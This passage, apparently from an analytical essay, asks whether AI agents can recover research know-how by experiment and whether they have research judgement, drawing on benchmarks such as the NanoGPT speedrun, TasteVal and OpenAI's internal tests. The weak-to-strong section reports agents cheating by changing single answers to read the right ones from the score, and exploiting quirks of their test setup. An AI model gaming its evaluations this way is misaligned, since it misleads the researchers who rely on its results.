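Li and colleagues tried to avoid contamination by testing PaperRepro only on papers from 2025 onwards. But it ran on Claude Opus 4.5, which came out in late 2025, and several of the test papers date from January 2025, so the model may have seen some of their code. In RECLAIM, every model is newer than the papers, and contamination would mostly raise scores on papers with public code, since the others had no official code to memorise. Memorised code could therefore explain part of the drop from 41% to 15%.

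Researchers can test directly whether a model has memorized a paper. *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (2026) describes giving a model a paper's reference and main claim, without the data, and asking for the size of the published effect. An answer very close to the published one suggests memorization. The study's results largely held up after this check. An equivalent test for machine learning would ask the agent for settings the paper omits before letting it run anything. A correct answer could still come from the field's conventions, so only unusual settings would be informative.

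*FrontierOR* (2026) tests how well models design algorithms for large optimisation problems. Its tasks are taken from published papers and rewritten to hide their origin, and it includes an audit of whether models recognise them anyway. Claude Fable 5 showed signs of knowing the source paper for 103 of the 180 tasks, while no other model did so for more than 30. When the researchers dropped every task that any model seemed to recognise, 74 remained, and the same models still led on solution quality. A model that remembered part of an algorithm still had to understand the problem and write a working program.

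## Recovering missing know-how by running experiments

The third premise of the frozen-model argument is that a model can't make up for missing know-how while it works without using an impractical amount of time and compute. One objection is that an agent can find a missing trick by trying things until one works. For each attempt at the sapphire measurement, the Glasgow physicists had to hang a crystal and pump out the air. A machine-learning agent can change a line of code, start a run and read the score a few minutes later. PaperRepro depended on this kind of feedback more than on any other part of its design. The strength of the objection depends on how many runs the agent needs and how much time and compute each one takes.

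### How many runs a missing trick costs

Suppose an agent has to settle ten unknown choices, each with five plausible options. If the choices don't affect one another, the agent can test them one at a time while holding the others fixed, and 50 runs are enough. If the best option for each choice depends on all the others, the agent may have to try every combination, which takes

5¹⁰ = 9,765,625

runs. With five-minute runs on one GPU, 50 runs take about four hours and 9.8 million take about 93 years.

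Most real problems fall somewhere in between. If choices interact only in pairs, there are 45 pairs with 25 combinations each, so the agent needs at most 1,125 runs, or about four days. Repeating each run eight times to average out the effect of the random seed turns 50 runs into 400. The calculation also assumes that the agent knows which ten choices to test, and nobody comparing PPO programs would have thought to include the Atari library's frame limit.

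Testing one setting at a time can work well when the signal is clear. Anthropic describes a routine upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computing cluster and very little explanation. Claude tried one setting after another until it found the obscure debugging flag that caused the crashes, and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours instead of the usual two or three days.

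### When small trials stand in for large ones

Some effects appear only at full scale, so each test for them requires a full training run. At $1 million a run, even the 50 tests of the easy case would cost $50 million. In a July report, METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI agents, notes that developers may have to spend millions of dollars on computing to judge a change to pretraining accurately.

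Researchers reduce this cost by testing ideas on small models and extrapolating. A model's prediction error usually falls smoothly as its developers use more computing power, C, and a scaling law describes the curve, often in the form

L(C) = E + A · C^(−α),

where E is the error that no amount of computing removes. Researchers measure L at several small budgets, fit A, α and E, and read off the error they should expect from a large run.

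A single small trial can be misleading. For example, an old method might have A = 1 and α = 0.10, and a new one A = 1.05 and α = 0.12. Their errors above E are as follows.

| Computing power | Old method | New method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 1.050 |
| 10 | 0.794 | 0.797 |
| 100 | 0.631 | 0.604 |
| 1,000 | 0.501 | 0.458 |

An agent that tested both methods only at the smallest budget would reject the new one, even though it is clearly better for large models. Testing at two budgets would show the gap closing, unless random variation between runs hid it.

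Cases like this may be common among the ideas that matter most. METR (2026) cites a finding by Gundlach and colleagues that the biggest gains in efficiency come from innovations whose benefits grow with scale, such as the transformer. Small trials can still find such innovations. The Muon optimiser came out of the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small copy of GPT-2 as fast as possible, and developers have since used it to train the trillion-parameter model Kimi K2. But extrapolation can't help if small models show no effect at all, as would have been the case with DeepSeek's first attempts at reinforcement learning on its smaller models.

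### Search with a fast, exact score

The 52-fold speedup that Clark cites comes from a test in which Anthropic has each new model make training code run as fast as possible while still passing fixed correctness checks. Claude Mythos Preview achieved that result in April 2026, whereas Claude Opus 4 had averaged about a 3-fold speedup in May 2025. Anthropic says a skilled person takes four to eight hours to reach a 4-fold speedup, but that is a modest target, and the same person might get much further in a week. Anthropic also warns that the speedup depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves.

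This task is nearly ideal for trial and error because every attempt produces an exact time and the checks reject code that gives wrong answers. Programmers have also published many standard ways to speed up code, so the rise from 3 to 52 could come as much from better recall and better programming as from anything the models discovered during the test. Still, any private know-how the models lacked evidently didn't hold them back much on this task.

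Andrej Karpathy's test of a system he called autoresearch gives better evidence of discovery, because the agent was improving code that Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, had already worked on himself. *The Karpathy Loop* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the agent ran 700 experiments over two days on 630 lines of code for training a small language model, and found 20 improvements. When Karpathy applied all 20 to a somewhat larger model, it trained 11% faster.

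*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) reports that each run took about five minutes on one GPU. The 680 or so failures used less than 60 hours of one GPU's time, and this small amount of computing substituted for knowing in advance what would fail. Karpathy said that he hadn't found the agent's improvements by hand and that they added up. Most were small adjustments, such as new constants for the optimiser. The agent also changed the random seed, but a gain from that is luck and may not carry over to another model. Karpathy did not consider the results novel research and found agents "cagey" about open-ended ideas.

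Critics said Karpathy had rediscovered AutoML, a family of older methods that search automatically for good settings and designs. He replied that those methods were far weaker, because his agent could write any code it liked, learn from earlier experiments and look things up online. This difference affects how many experiments are needed. A blind search over 5¹⁰ combinations is impractical, but an agent that already knows the usual values from pretraining can ignore most of them, so pretraining reduces the number of experiments even when it doesn't supply the answer.

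Karpathy expects the leading laboratories to let groups of agents tune small models and then try the most promising ideas on larger and larger ones. He called this "just engineering", though he acknowledged it is much more complex at scale. His own 20 improvements still helped on a model one step larger.

### Training a strong model with a weak teacher

Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave agents a more open problem: how to train a strong model when the only available teacher is a weaker one. The weak teacher stands in for people who may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. In these experiments the teacher had 0.5 billion parameters and the student had 4 billion. The main task was to predict which of two chat replies people preferred. The score was the share of the performance gap that a method recovered,

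(s − w) / (c − w),

where w is the weak teacher's performance, c is the student's performance after training on correct answers, and s is its performance after training with the new method.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best score was 0.23. Nine agents built on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for a combined 800 hours over five days and reached 0.97. The computing and model use cost about $18,000.

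The agents had some advantages in this contest. They started with the code for the human baselines and could submit answers for scoring without limit, so they could tune their methods to the test. Some cheated, for instance by changing one answer at a time and watching the score to learn which answer was right. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the team disqualified the cheating it found. People also chose the problem and gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting direction. Without these directions, the agents quickly settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, though they still scored nearly three times the human baseline.

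Even so, the agents succeeded in many directions that the researchers had expected to fail. An agent with the researchers' intuitions might have skipped them, so some of the missing know-how was not useful in this case.

The results transferred unevenly. The best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, while another top method worked on mathematics but made coding worse. When the team tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, performance improved by half a point, which was within the noise. Wen and colleagues suspect their way of reading the model's preferences was too simple, and they tried only one idea, so this is weak evidence that the methods can't work at scale. But they also found that agents tend to exploit quirks of the models and data they are given. Ideas involving reinforcement learning mostly failed on the small models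 and might have done better on large ones.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, had more success with transfer. Their agents looked for ways to reduce ten faults in small models, including deception and flattery, using training runs of about 30 minutes on one GPU. For every fault, the chosen method also helped on a model 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. The larger models had at most 14 billion parameters, so the increase in size was still small compared with the gap to a frontier model.

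The team also tried working directly on a frontier model. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 and tested more than 50 solutions. The best closed 65% of the gap to a perfect safety score, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. The winning solution used only about 2,400 examples, so, unlike in pretraining, a trial on a full-sized model took little compute and the agent didn't need a small model to stand in for it.

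Chen and colleagues also tested whether human ideas would help. They ran 30 searches that each began with an idea from an experienced safety researcher and 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. The two groups performed about equally well, so the agents apparently didn't need a starting idea. However, a written idea leaves out whatever judgement its author would have used while developing it, and the safety researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results.

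### Repeating the NanoGPT speedrun

The speedrun makes it possible to compare what agents find with what people found earlier. Contestants train a 124-million-parameter model on eight GPUs until its prediction error falls to a fixed level, and each new record comes with its code. Zhao, Magka and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, turned 19 of the early records into tasks. The agent receives the code for one record and tries to match the next. If the old record took t₁ seconds, the next human record took t₂ and the agent's code takes t′, the agent has recovered

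(t₁ − t′) / (t₁ − t₂)

of the human speedup.

The agents worked either without help or with hints about what changed in the next record. The results below are for OpenAI's o3-mini, generally the best of the four models tested. The ranges cover five ways of organising the search.

| Hint | Average share of the speedup recovered |
|---|---|
| None | Less than 20% |
| Pseudocode (an outline of the program) | 40–43% |
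| Description in words | 16–26% |
| Short paper | 12–25% |
| All three | 24–46% |

The short paper described the same change as the pseudocode but helped o3-mini much less. This fits the evidence that papers leave out details a programmer needs, although pseudocode is also easier to turn into a program. Even with the pseudocode, o3-mini recovered less than half of the speedup, so a lack of information can't have been its only problem. One record depended on a software library that may have been too new for the models to have learned about. When Zhao and colleagues added an explanation of the library with examples, o3-mini's result on that record fell from 10% to 6%.

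The agent also had trouble building on its own work. With all the hints, o3-mini recovered about 60% of the first speedup. Starting from its own code, it recovered about 20% of the second and none of the third.

These models date from early 2025, and newer ones do far better in a related contest that counts training steps instead of seconds and allows changes mainly to the optimiser and its settings. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes two agents that made about 10,000 runs in two weeks, using some 14,000 GPU-hours. The better one, built on Claude Opus 4.7, needed 2,930 steps, compared with a human baseline of 2,990.

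Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* covers 153 runs by 18 models without internet access. The runs started from a program that needed 3,290 steps, while the best human entry needed 2,600. Claude Fable 5 reached 2,726 steps in just under nine days, closing 82% of the gap. Claude Opus 5 closed 54% and GPT-5.5 closed 8%.

No run produced a fundamentally new method, and the successful techniques all resembled published ones. Most models found similar ideas but differed in how they tested them. Weaker models rejected ideas after one unlucky seed or because of bugs in their own code. Grok 4.5 twice lost a useful technique this way. Stronger models repeated tests with borderline results and retried rejected ideas after the rest of the program had changed. When Fable 5 could no longer improve the program by changing one setting at a time, it tried pairs of changes that were harmful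 separately but helpful together.

Prime Intellect told the models roughly how much results vary between runs, but its estimate was slightly too high. In 62 of about 100 runs, the model measured the variation itself. Prime Intellect deliberately didn't mention that results vary a little even when the seed stays the same, but the model discovered this in 42 runs. The variation on one seed is much smaller than the variation between seeds, so comparing two programs on the same seed gives a clearer answer for the same amount of compute. This is the sort of laboratory craft that Collins saw in Checkhov, and the models either learned it from text and earlier training or worked it out during the run. A frozen model loses such findings when its session ends unless it writes them down, which is why each of Chen's agents kept a memory file.

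The 82% probably overstates how much Fable 5 discovered by experiment, because its training data may have included some of the speedrun's records. Prime Intellect also usually started at least three runs per model and continued the most promising.

### Easy gains, then a stall

If an agent can find a week's worth of improvements overnight, running it for a month might seem to yield far more. Cunningham and Shetty, who work at METR, explain why it may not. They compare possible improvements to apples on a tree. People can reach every apple, but the agent can reach only those below a certain height, which make up a share λ of the total. If x_H and x_A are the amounts spent on people and agents, and r_H and r_A are the rates at which they find apples, the share left on the tree is

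λ · e^(−r_H·x_H − r_A·x_A) + (1 − λ) · e^(−r_H·x_H).

Spending on agents reduces only the first term. Suppose that λ is 0.3, nobody pays for human work, and one agent run makes r_A·x_A equal to 2. The run picks 26% of the apples. A second run of the same length raises the total to 29%, and further runs can't raise it above 30%. A better model can reach higher apples, so each new release should bring another burst of progress. Cunningham and Shetty loosely estimate that agents in March 2026 could find improvements worth between a week and a month of professional work before they stalled.

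METR tested this by starting six models from the speedrun's 78th record, which took about 86 seconds, and spending up to $10,000 on each. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress, but their gains disappeared when METR repeated the measurements. Claude Opus 4.8 made a real improvement of about 1.5%, and GPT-5.5 made one of about 1%. The speedrun's maintainer would have accepted roughly 70% of their ideas, but described the changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs".

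METR estimated that people need about 16 hours of work, or $2,500, for each 1% improvement. On that estimate, agents did at least as well as people only up to a budget of $0 to $3,300, depending on the model. If each 1% instead cost $1,000 of human work, the limit for Opus 4.8 would fall to $120, and if it cost $10,000, the limit would rise to $14,400.

Fable 5's run on the other contest looks less like a stall. It saved 280 steps in the first day and, more slowly, another 284 over the following week or so. Fable 5 is a newer model, and it started well behind the human record, where known improvements were still available. METR's agents started from a record that already included work by other agents, so many of the easy improvements had already been made.

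Some of those earlier agents had found things that people had missed. METR describes how Station, an agent from Dualverse AI, discovered that the program had been silently ignoring one of its settings, a bug people had overlooked for months. In Collins's terms, this was unrecognised knowledge, which the contestants could not have passed on in conversation.

METR also interviewed two of the most successful human contestants. They spent most of their time on ideas that failed, including about 20 hours on dead ends around a single record. Each had spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on computing across all their records, and one said ideas were the bottleneck. Experience had improved their intuition, but the remaining improvements had become harder to find, so they were no faster than before.

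The speedrun also gives a rough measure of how much extra effort it takes to discover a trick rather than read about it. METR had a language model estimate the work behind each record, and original improvements came out at about eight times as much effort per 1% as those copied from published work. The estimates are crude, since they matched the contestants' own recollections only weakly. But if the ratio is anywhere near right, an agent that has to rediscover a laboratory's private tricks needs several times as much effort as it would if it could read about them, even on a model that trains in under two minutes.

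## Whether models have learned research judgement

An agent that knows which experiments to skip needs to run far fewer experiments. This skill is part of research judgement, or "taste". Researchers have tested several parts of that judgement separately: predicting which of two ideas will work, choosing the next step in a project, judging a written proposal, and choosing which problem to work on.

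Many people consider judgement the most tacit part of research. Experienced researchers often can't say why an idea strikes them as promising, and papers rarely mention the ideas their authors rejected. Judgement is also slow to learn. A programmer finds out within minutes whether a fix worked, but a researcher may wait a year to find out whether a project was worth starting, and she never sees how the project she rejected would have gone.

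Others think judgement is ordinary pattern learning. On this view, someone who sees enough ideas succeed and fail learns to recognise the promising ones, even if she can't explain how. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* that a language model could learn this faster than a person, because it can take in far more papers and results. Anthropic likewise thinks taste "might be just another AI capability", which models lack at first and later acquire, as they did with explaining jokes. If this is right, models should do well where results are plentiful and arrive quickly, and worst at choosing problems, since even a long career supplies few examples.

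### Predicting which idea will work

Wen's group compared pairs of competing methods, such as two ways of tricking a chatbot into ignoring its safety training. Both methods in a pair came from the same conference paper, so their results were comparable. Each pair had results on at least three standard tests, and the model had to predict which method had won on most of them. In each of the 1,585 test pairs, at least one method was published after June 2024, the training cutoff of the main model, GPT-4.1. If the model changed its answer when the order of the two methods was reversed, the answer counted as wrong.

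GPT-4.1 scored 51.9%, even with a system that searched earlier papers for it, and OpenAI's reasoning models did little better. Wen and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 older pairs, labelled only with which idea had won, and its accuracy rose to 77%. A laboratory testing one idea from each of 100 such pairs would pick the better idea about 77 times with this system, compared with about 50 times if it chose at random.

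Five experts judged each of 45 difficult pairs about language processing, and their majority vote was right on 22 (48.9%). The fine-tuned system was right on 29 (64.4%). Using the best expert on each topic, whom Wen and colleagues could identify only after seeing the answers, would have raised the human total only to 27. The experts spent about nine minutes on each pair and worked from summaries, and with so few pairs, luck could explain a good part of the difference. Still, the frozen-model argument depends on experts knowing something models lack, and on this task the experts' majority vote was no better than chance.

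To test whether the system relied on superficial clues, Wen's group added the names of famous laboratories to the losing ideas, and accuracy hardly changed. They also had a language model propose shortcuts, such as preferring the more specialised idea, and checked 289 of them. The system averaged 81.3% accuracy on pairs where the shortcut pointed to the winner and 68.5% where it didn't. It probably relied on such clues somewhat, but it usually picked the winner without them.

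The cleanest test used unpublished ideas. Researchers had spent an average of 103 hours implementing each one, and the system had to predict whether each idea would beat an existing method. It was right on 21 of 33, and random guessing would do at least as well about 8% of the time.

*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) reports a similar result with a much smaller model. Mule and colleagues built 11,488 pairs of ideas from public leaderboards, which list how competing methods scored on a standard test. After fine-tuning on most of the pairs, a model with 8 billion parameters picked the winner in 77.1% of the rest. GPT-5, without that training, picked it in 61.1%. The training and test ideas came from the same years, so the model was not predicting future results, although Mule and colleagues report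 that the skill carried over to newer leaderboards in other fields and to Wen's pairs. Leaderboard scores also come from different papers, so a method may have won because it was better tuned.

### Choosing the next step

Anthropic tested this part of judgement on its own researchers' work. It picked 129 moments when a researcher took a detour while investigating a problem, such as why a training run kept crashing. The moments came from sessions with Anthropic's coding agent between January and March 2026. Claude models saw only the work before the detour and suggested a next step. Another Claude, which saw how the session turned out, judged whether the model's step or the researcher's was better. The step from Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, was judged better 51% of the time. For Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026, the figure was 64%.

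As Air Street Press points out, this comparison favours the models, because Anthropic chose moments when the researcher could have done better. In a footnote, Anthropic describes another 127 moments when the researcher's next move was strong. In those cases, the judge rated the models' suggestions better only about 20% of the time.

Suppose that a share d of all moments are detours and the rest are strong moves. A model that won 64% of the time on the detours and 20% on the strong moves would beat the researcher at a share

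0.64d + 0.20(1 − d)

of all moments. This exceeds one half only if d is above about 68%, and few experienced researchers can go wrong that often. The calculation is a little unfair to the model, since a suggestion that merely equals a strong human move doesn't count as a win. But it shows why the 64% does not mean that Mythos Preview should have been running the sessions.

The 127 strong moments also suggest that the judge did not simply favour Claude's suggestions. The comparison is still biased in another way, because the judge knew that the researcher's step had led to a detour, but nobody carried out the model's step, which might have led to a worse one. Laboratory logs have the same selective labels problem. The rise from 51% to 64% is more informative than either figure alone, because both figures come from the same moments.

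In *The Tasteful Agent*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) avoid the problem by using points where agents had tried both directions. In some cases, two attempts at the same task took different directions and only one succeeded. In others, a single agent abandoned one direction and then succeeded with another. A model sees the work up to that point and chooses between the two directions, and its choice counts only if it stays the same when the order of the options is reversed. Of the 502 questions, 112 come from machine-learning research and the rest from software engineering.

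The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, averaged 59.7% across the two subjects. Guessing afresh each time would score 25%, but guessing once and keeping that answer would score 50%, so 59.7% is not impressive. Across 14 models, average accuracy was 62.3% when a decisive fact was already visible and 21.0% when only later work could settle the matter. Pan and colleagues tested two models with more reasoning, and it made almost no difference.

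Perhaps nobody could do well on the hardest of these questions, because the deciding evidence did not exist yet. But these are the questions that require judgement, since careful reading can settle many of the others. Luck also affects the answers, because a good decision can still lead to a failed run. To reduce this problem, Pan's group kept only questions where several judge models agreed on the better direction after reading the full record.

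A researcher who makes a bad choice can usually look at the result and choose again, but a test with a single question doesn't allow this. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested whole sequences of choices in *TasteVal*. They wrote eight new machine-learning tasks, on subjects such as selecting pretraining data, and kept the details secret so that models could not train on them. A model or a human expert described each experiment in words. For every participant, Claude Opus 4.8 then wrote the code, ran it and reported back. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of computing on one GPU.

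Their measure of judgement is the compute multiplier,

C_expert / C_model,

where each C is the GPU time needed to reach the same score. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt set the standard. OpenAI's o1 had a multiplier of 0.07. Claude Opus 5.5 had one of 2.3 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), so it needed less than half of the experts' computing time. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost about $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert. Since December 2025 the leading models' multiplier has doubled about every three months.

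Models have also become better at predicting results, which lets a researcher skip some experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from a description of each and the results of earlier ones in the same run. The best models closed about half the gap between naively guessing that the score would not change and the best accuracy that random variation allows.

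This is the best evidence that a frozen model can plan experiments as well as an expert, at least when it has a clear goal and a quick, reliable score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The drop could be chance because there were only four tasks. The experts also did not have to work without the score.

Models were also worse than the experts at judging whether a result was meaningful. In the strongest human attempts, the experts first measured how much scores varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different seed. Strong models did repeat borderline tests in the NanoGPT speedrun, where the instructions included a rough figure for how much results varied, so models may know to repeat experiments but not always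 do it.

Success on these tasks did not require much invention either. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model search the literature for the components of 540 final submissions by models, and it classed none of the submissions as containing something new. None of the experts' submissions contained anything new either.

### Judging proposals

Some research can't be scored quickly, so *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) used the opinions of experienced researchers instead. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 AI safety research proposals, and ten safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5. Four people read each proposal. They first scored it alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

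At first, one researcher's preference between two proposals matched that of people outside the pair only 53% of the time. After the discussions, agreement reached 68% when the first researcher felt strongly confident. Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs of proposals that a strongly confident researcher had scored at least two points apart. This left 92 pairs, on which they put human agreement at 77%.

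Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 60% of the pairs, or 48% when it reasoned less. Every other model scored within the range that guessing could produce. The scores showed no clear upward trend like the one in TasteVal, and Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which lead on many other tests, scored near chance. However, each figure is uncertain by about ten points in either direction.

Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. Based on its overall score, it got only about a quarter of the other 18 right, which is worse than guessing. In those 18 pairs, both proposals answered the same question, and models tended to choose the one that answered it more directly, although their instructions included the researchers' guidance not to focus on this. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, models improved by 17 points on these pairs. At least some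 of the errors therefore came from a habit of sticking too closely to a request rather than from ignorance of the field.

The human figure of 77% is also flattering, because it comes from pairs chosen because somebody felt sure about them, and the researchers, unlike the models, had talked to a colleague first. More importantly, nobody carried out the proposals, so the researchers may agree with one another and still be wrong, as the experts in Wen's study often were about which idea would win. Baig and colleagues found that 23% of the early disagreements came from different expectations about things like how well a technique would work, which an experiment might have settled. Another 17% came from someone misreading the proposal. A model that learned to match these researchers perfectly would copy some of their mistakes.

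TastyBench, a 2025 test that Baig and colleagues cite, measures judgement by how quickly papers gain citations, which provide far more data than ten researchers can. Jaffe and Sherburn object that such tests use finished papers and so don't show whether a model can choose well before anyone knows the outcome.

*AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) describes a model that learned from citations to judge which ideas would have more impact. The model could also judge papers from later years and from fields outside its training. The improvement remained when the papers being compared had similar authors, institutions, dates and topics, so the model had learned more than which authors and institutions are famous.

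But citations reflect fashion as well as quality. In late 2024, when several groups were using tree search to copy o1, a new paper on tree search might well have attracted more citations than a warning that it didn't work, even though a company would have gained more from the warning. Predicting citations therefore depends more on knowing what other researchers will find interesting than on knowing what will improve a model.

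### Choosing the problem

People chose the problem in all of the tests so far, and in Anthropic's automated safety research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents devise methods for reducing certain faults, and gave 28 experienced researchers up to eight hours to do the same. The agents' best methods beat the researchers' methods, but people had decided which faults to study and how to measure them.

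*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing the choice itself. The researchers gave six models the literature of four areas of AI up to the end of 2025, and the models wrote more than 90,000 proposals. A language model then compared the proposals with what researchers in those areas published in 2026. The figures below are for machine-learning systems, the largest area, and show the share of 2026 papers that matched a proposal on each point. Both models shown started from a given topic.

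| Source of the match | Problem | Motivation | Approach | Research plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other 2026 papers | 28.3% | 42.6% | 4.0% | 7.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 10.0% | 20.3% | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 1.8% | 3.0% | 0.1% | Under 0.1% |

Across all models and areas, proposals matched the papers' ideas at about 18% of the rate at which the papers matched one another. Part of this gap comes from the difference in set size, because each set had only 300 proposals and this area had 5,188 papers. But when Zhong and colleagues enlarged the sets for two models to the size of the human literature, matches increased slowly and stayed well below the human level.

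Zhong's group concludes that models are better at finding a direction than at turning it into a concrete approach. In one area, models with assigned topics covered most of the tasks and methods that researchers used. But the researchers who ran the test supplied those topics and allocated them largely by how common they were in the literature, so this coverage is weak evidence that a model can find a good topic for itself.

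A proposal that matches no paper could also be a good idea that everyone else missed. To check this, eleven reviewers rated 192 documents, half of them proposals and half papers from 2026, without being told which were which. For expected success, they gave the papers an average of 71 out of 100 and the proposals 50. Proposals that matched no paper scored lowest, at 47. However, the reviewers suspected AI authorship in 86% of their reviews of the proposals, which may have lowered the scores. Llama 4 Scout matched more human ideas than any other model, yet its proposals got the lowest ratings, so matching is a poor guide to quality. None of the six models tested was among the strongest of 2026.

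*Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) tested models' choice of research questions in political economy separately from their study designs. The newest models designed better studies than those a leading political scientist had published, but they "mostly fail to pick better questions". The pattern-learning view would predict this, because the literature contains many examples of good design but little about the questions scholars considered and dropped.

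Anthropic still lists choosing problems as an advantage of human researchers, and says it is "genuinely unclear" whether today's training methods could teach models to do this. Like Clark, it argues that AI research needs this ability less often than people think, because most progress is incremental. In TasteVal, too, a model given a problem and a good measure of success could outperform experts without inventing anything. But someone still has to choose the problem and the measure, and a bad choice wastes every experiment that follows.

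### Pretraining or later training

Models encounter many research outcomes in pretraining, because papers report them. Wen's results suggest that this is not enough, since GPT-4.1 was near chance until it had trained on 6,000 labelled pairs. But the same training raised GPT-3.5's accuracy only from 45.0% to 53.7%, so GPT-4.1 must already have had something the older model lacked. Wen and colleagues suspect this was stronger reasoning and newer knowledge, as GPT-3.5's data ended in 2021. Pretraining probably gave GPT-4.1 much of what it needed, and the later training taught it to apply this to the task.

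Both groups also got their best results from models that picked winners without saying why, much as an experienced researcher might. When Wen's group fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to write out its reasoning first, accuracy was only 48%. Mule's model scored 71.35% when it gave reasons and 77.1% when it gave only an answer. The versions differed in their training, so the comparison is not exact, and poor training examples may explain Wen's result.

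Pan and colleagues also improved judgement through later training, by teaching a 27-billion-parameter model to imitate the reasoning of a copy of itself that had been told which direction was better. On software tasks outside its training set, the trained model's accuracy rose from 30.0% to 47.9%. Its advice also raised another agent's success rate on 41 tasks from 14.6% to 33.7%, but the advice had an unusual advantage because earlier attempts at the same tasks had already shown where the important decisions would come.

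The rapid rise on TasteVal is harder to explain. Outsiders can't separate the effects of pretraining and reinforcement learning in models such as Opus 5.5, because companies don't release versions from each stage. Jaffe and Sherburn think developers may not yet be training for this skill directly, in which case the rise is a by-product of general improvement. Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable outcomes is a plausible cause, since TasteVal's tasks also have clear scores. TASTE has no such scores, and most newer models did no better on it than older ones. In IdeaTaste, the two models from before 2026 matched more human ideas than the four newer ones.

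Developers need suitable examples to train the less measurable parts of judgement into a model before release. Air Street Press proposes training one model on papers alone and another on papers plus records of researchers' decisions, then asking both to rank possible experiments on unfamiliar projects. If the records helped only with projects from the laboratory that produced them, the model would have learned that laboratory's habits and history rather than a general skill.

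## How agents do with a laboratory's private know-how

An AI company's code, machines and past faults are mostly absent from public text, so an agent that starts work there is in much the same position as a new employee. A model with frozen weights returns to that position in each new session unless someone has saved notes for it. Work that depends on this private knowledge is the hardest case for such a model, and AI systems would have to take over that work to develop their own successors.

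### Problems that delayed OpenAI's projects

OpenAI built a test called OpenAI-Proof Q&A from 20 problems in its own research and engineering. According to the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), OpenAI's report on that model's tests and risks, each problem delayed a major project by at least a day, and some affected large training runs or launches. The problems are called "OpenAI-proof" because a team at OpenAI needed more than a day to find each answer. Typical problems are an unexpected drop in performance, an odd measurement during training or a subtle bug.

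The model works in a container, an isolated computing environment that holds the code and the files left by the original runs, such as logs and experiment data. It has to find and explain the cause, and it is graded on a single attempt. GPT-5.3-Codex did best of the three models compared in the card, solving 5.8% of the problems, while the newer GPT-5.5 did worse.

OpenAI dropped the test in July 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) explains that some of the problems turned out to be "not solvable under test conditions", which made the results hard to interpret. OpenAI did not publish the number of faulty problems, but they can't explain most of the failures unless nearly the whole test was faulty. If u of the 20 problems had no solution, a score of 5.8% on the whole test corresponds to

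5.8% × 20 / (20 − u)

on the others. That is 7.7% with five faulty problems and 11.6% with ten. It passes 50% only if at least 18 were faulty.

The models may have lacked something that OpenAI's staff knew, or they may have had all the evidence and reasoned badly about it. The choice of problems favours the second explanation. The test includes only problems that delayed a project by at least a day, so it leaves out faults that an experienced employee recognises at once because she has seen them before. Local know-how is most useful for those faults, and the problems that remain were hard even for people who had it.

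OpenAI's reason for dropping the test is some evidence for the first explanation. The company's staff had solved these problems, so they must have had the necessary information. If a model could not have solved some of them from the container, the container lacked something. The missing piece might have been the result of an experiment the model could not run, or a fact that an engineer knew and hadn't recorded. Giving the same containers to experienced engineers from another company would help decide between the explanations. Those engineers would also lack OpenAI's private knowledge, so if they succeeded where the model failed, the model probably failed because it diagnosed the problems poorly.

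### Other tests on private code and hardware

Models do much better on some other problems from inside OpenAI. One test uses 41 bugs from the company's research experiments that took experienced researchers hours or days to fix. GPT-5.5 had a median score of 50.5%, about the same as its predecessor, and was less reliable on the bugs that would have taken a person longest. GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, the two stronger models in the next family, improved on this but still solved only some of the difficult bugs. The test also includes six tasks in which a model must rediscover misbehaviour that researchers had found in an experiment, with no hint about what to look for.

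Monorepo-Bench uses changes that programmers made to a large internal code repository. The agent gets the code as it was before a change and a description of what the change should do, and hidden tests check the code it writes. OpenAI retired the benchmark in July because models were getting close to the maximum score.

KernelGen 1P tests whether an agent can write fast, low-level programs for OpenAI's own hardware. An engineer Owen interviewed in 2024 had to work out the undocumented design of AI chips to do this kind of work. The agent in KernelGen has an easier job because it gets reference materials and tests of correctness and speed. GPT-5.6 Sol performed strongly, which suggests that a model can learn to program unfamiliar hardware from documents and trial runs, without any change to its weights.

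| Test | What the agent has to produce | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Monorepo-Bench | A change to the code that passes hidden tests | Near the maximum by July 2026 |
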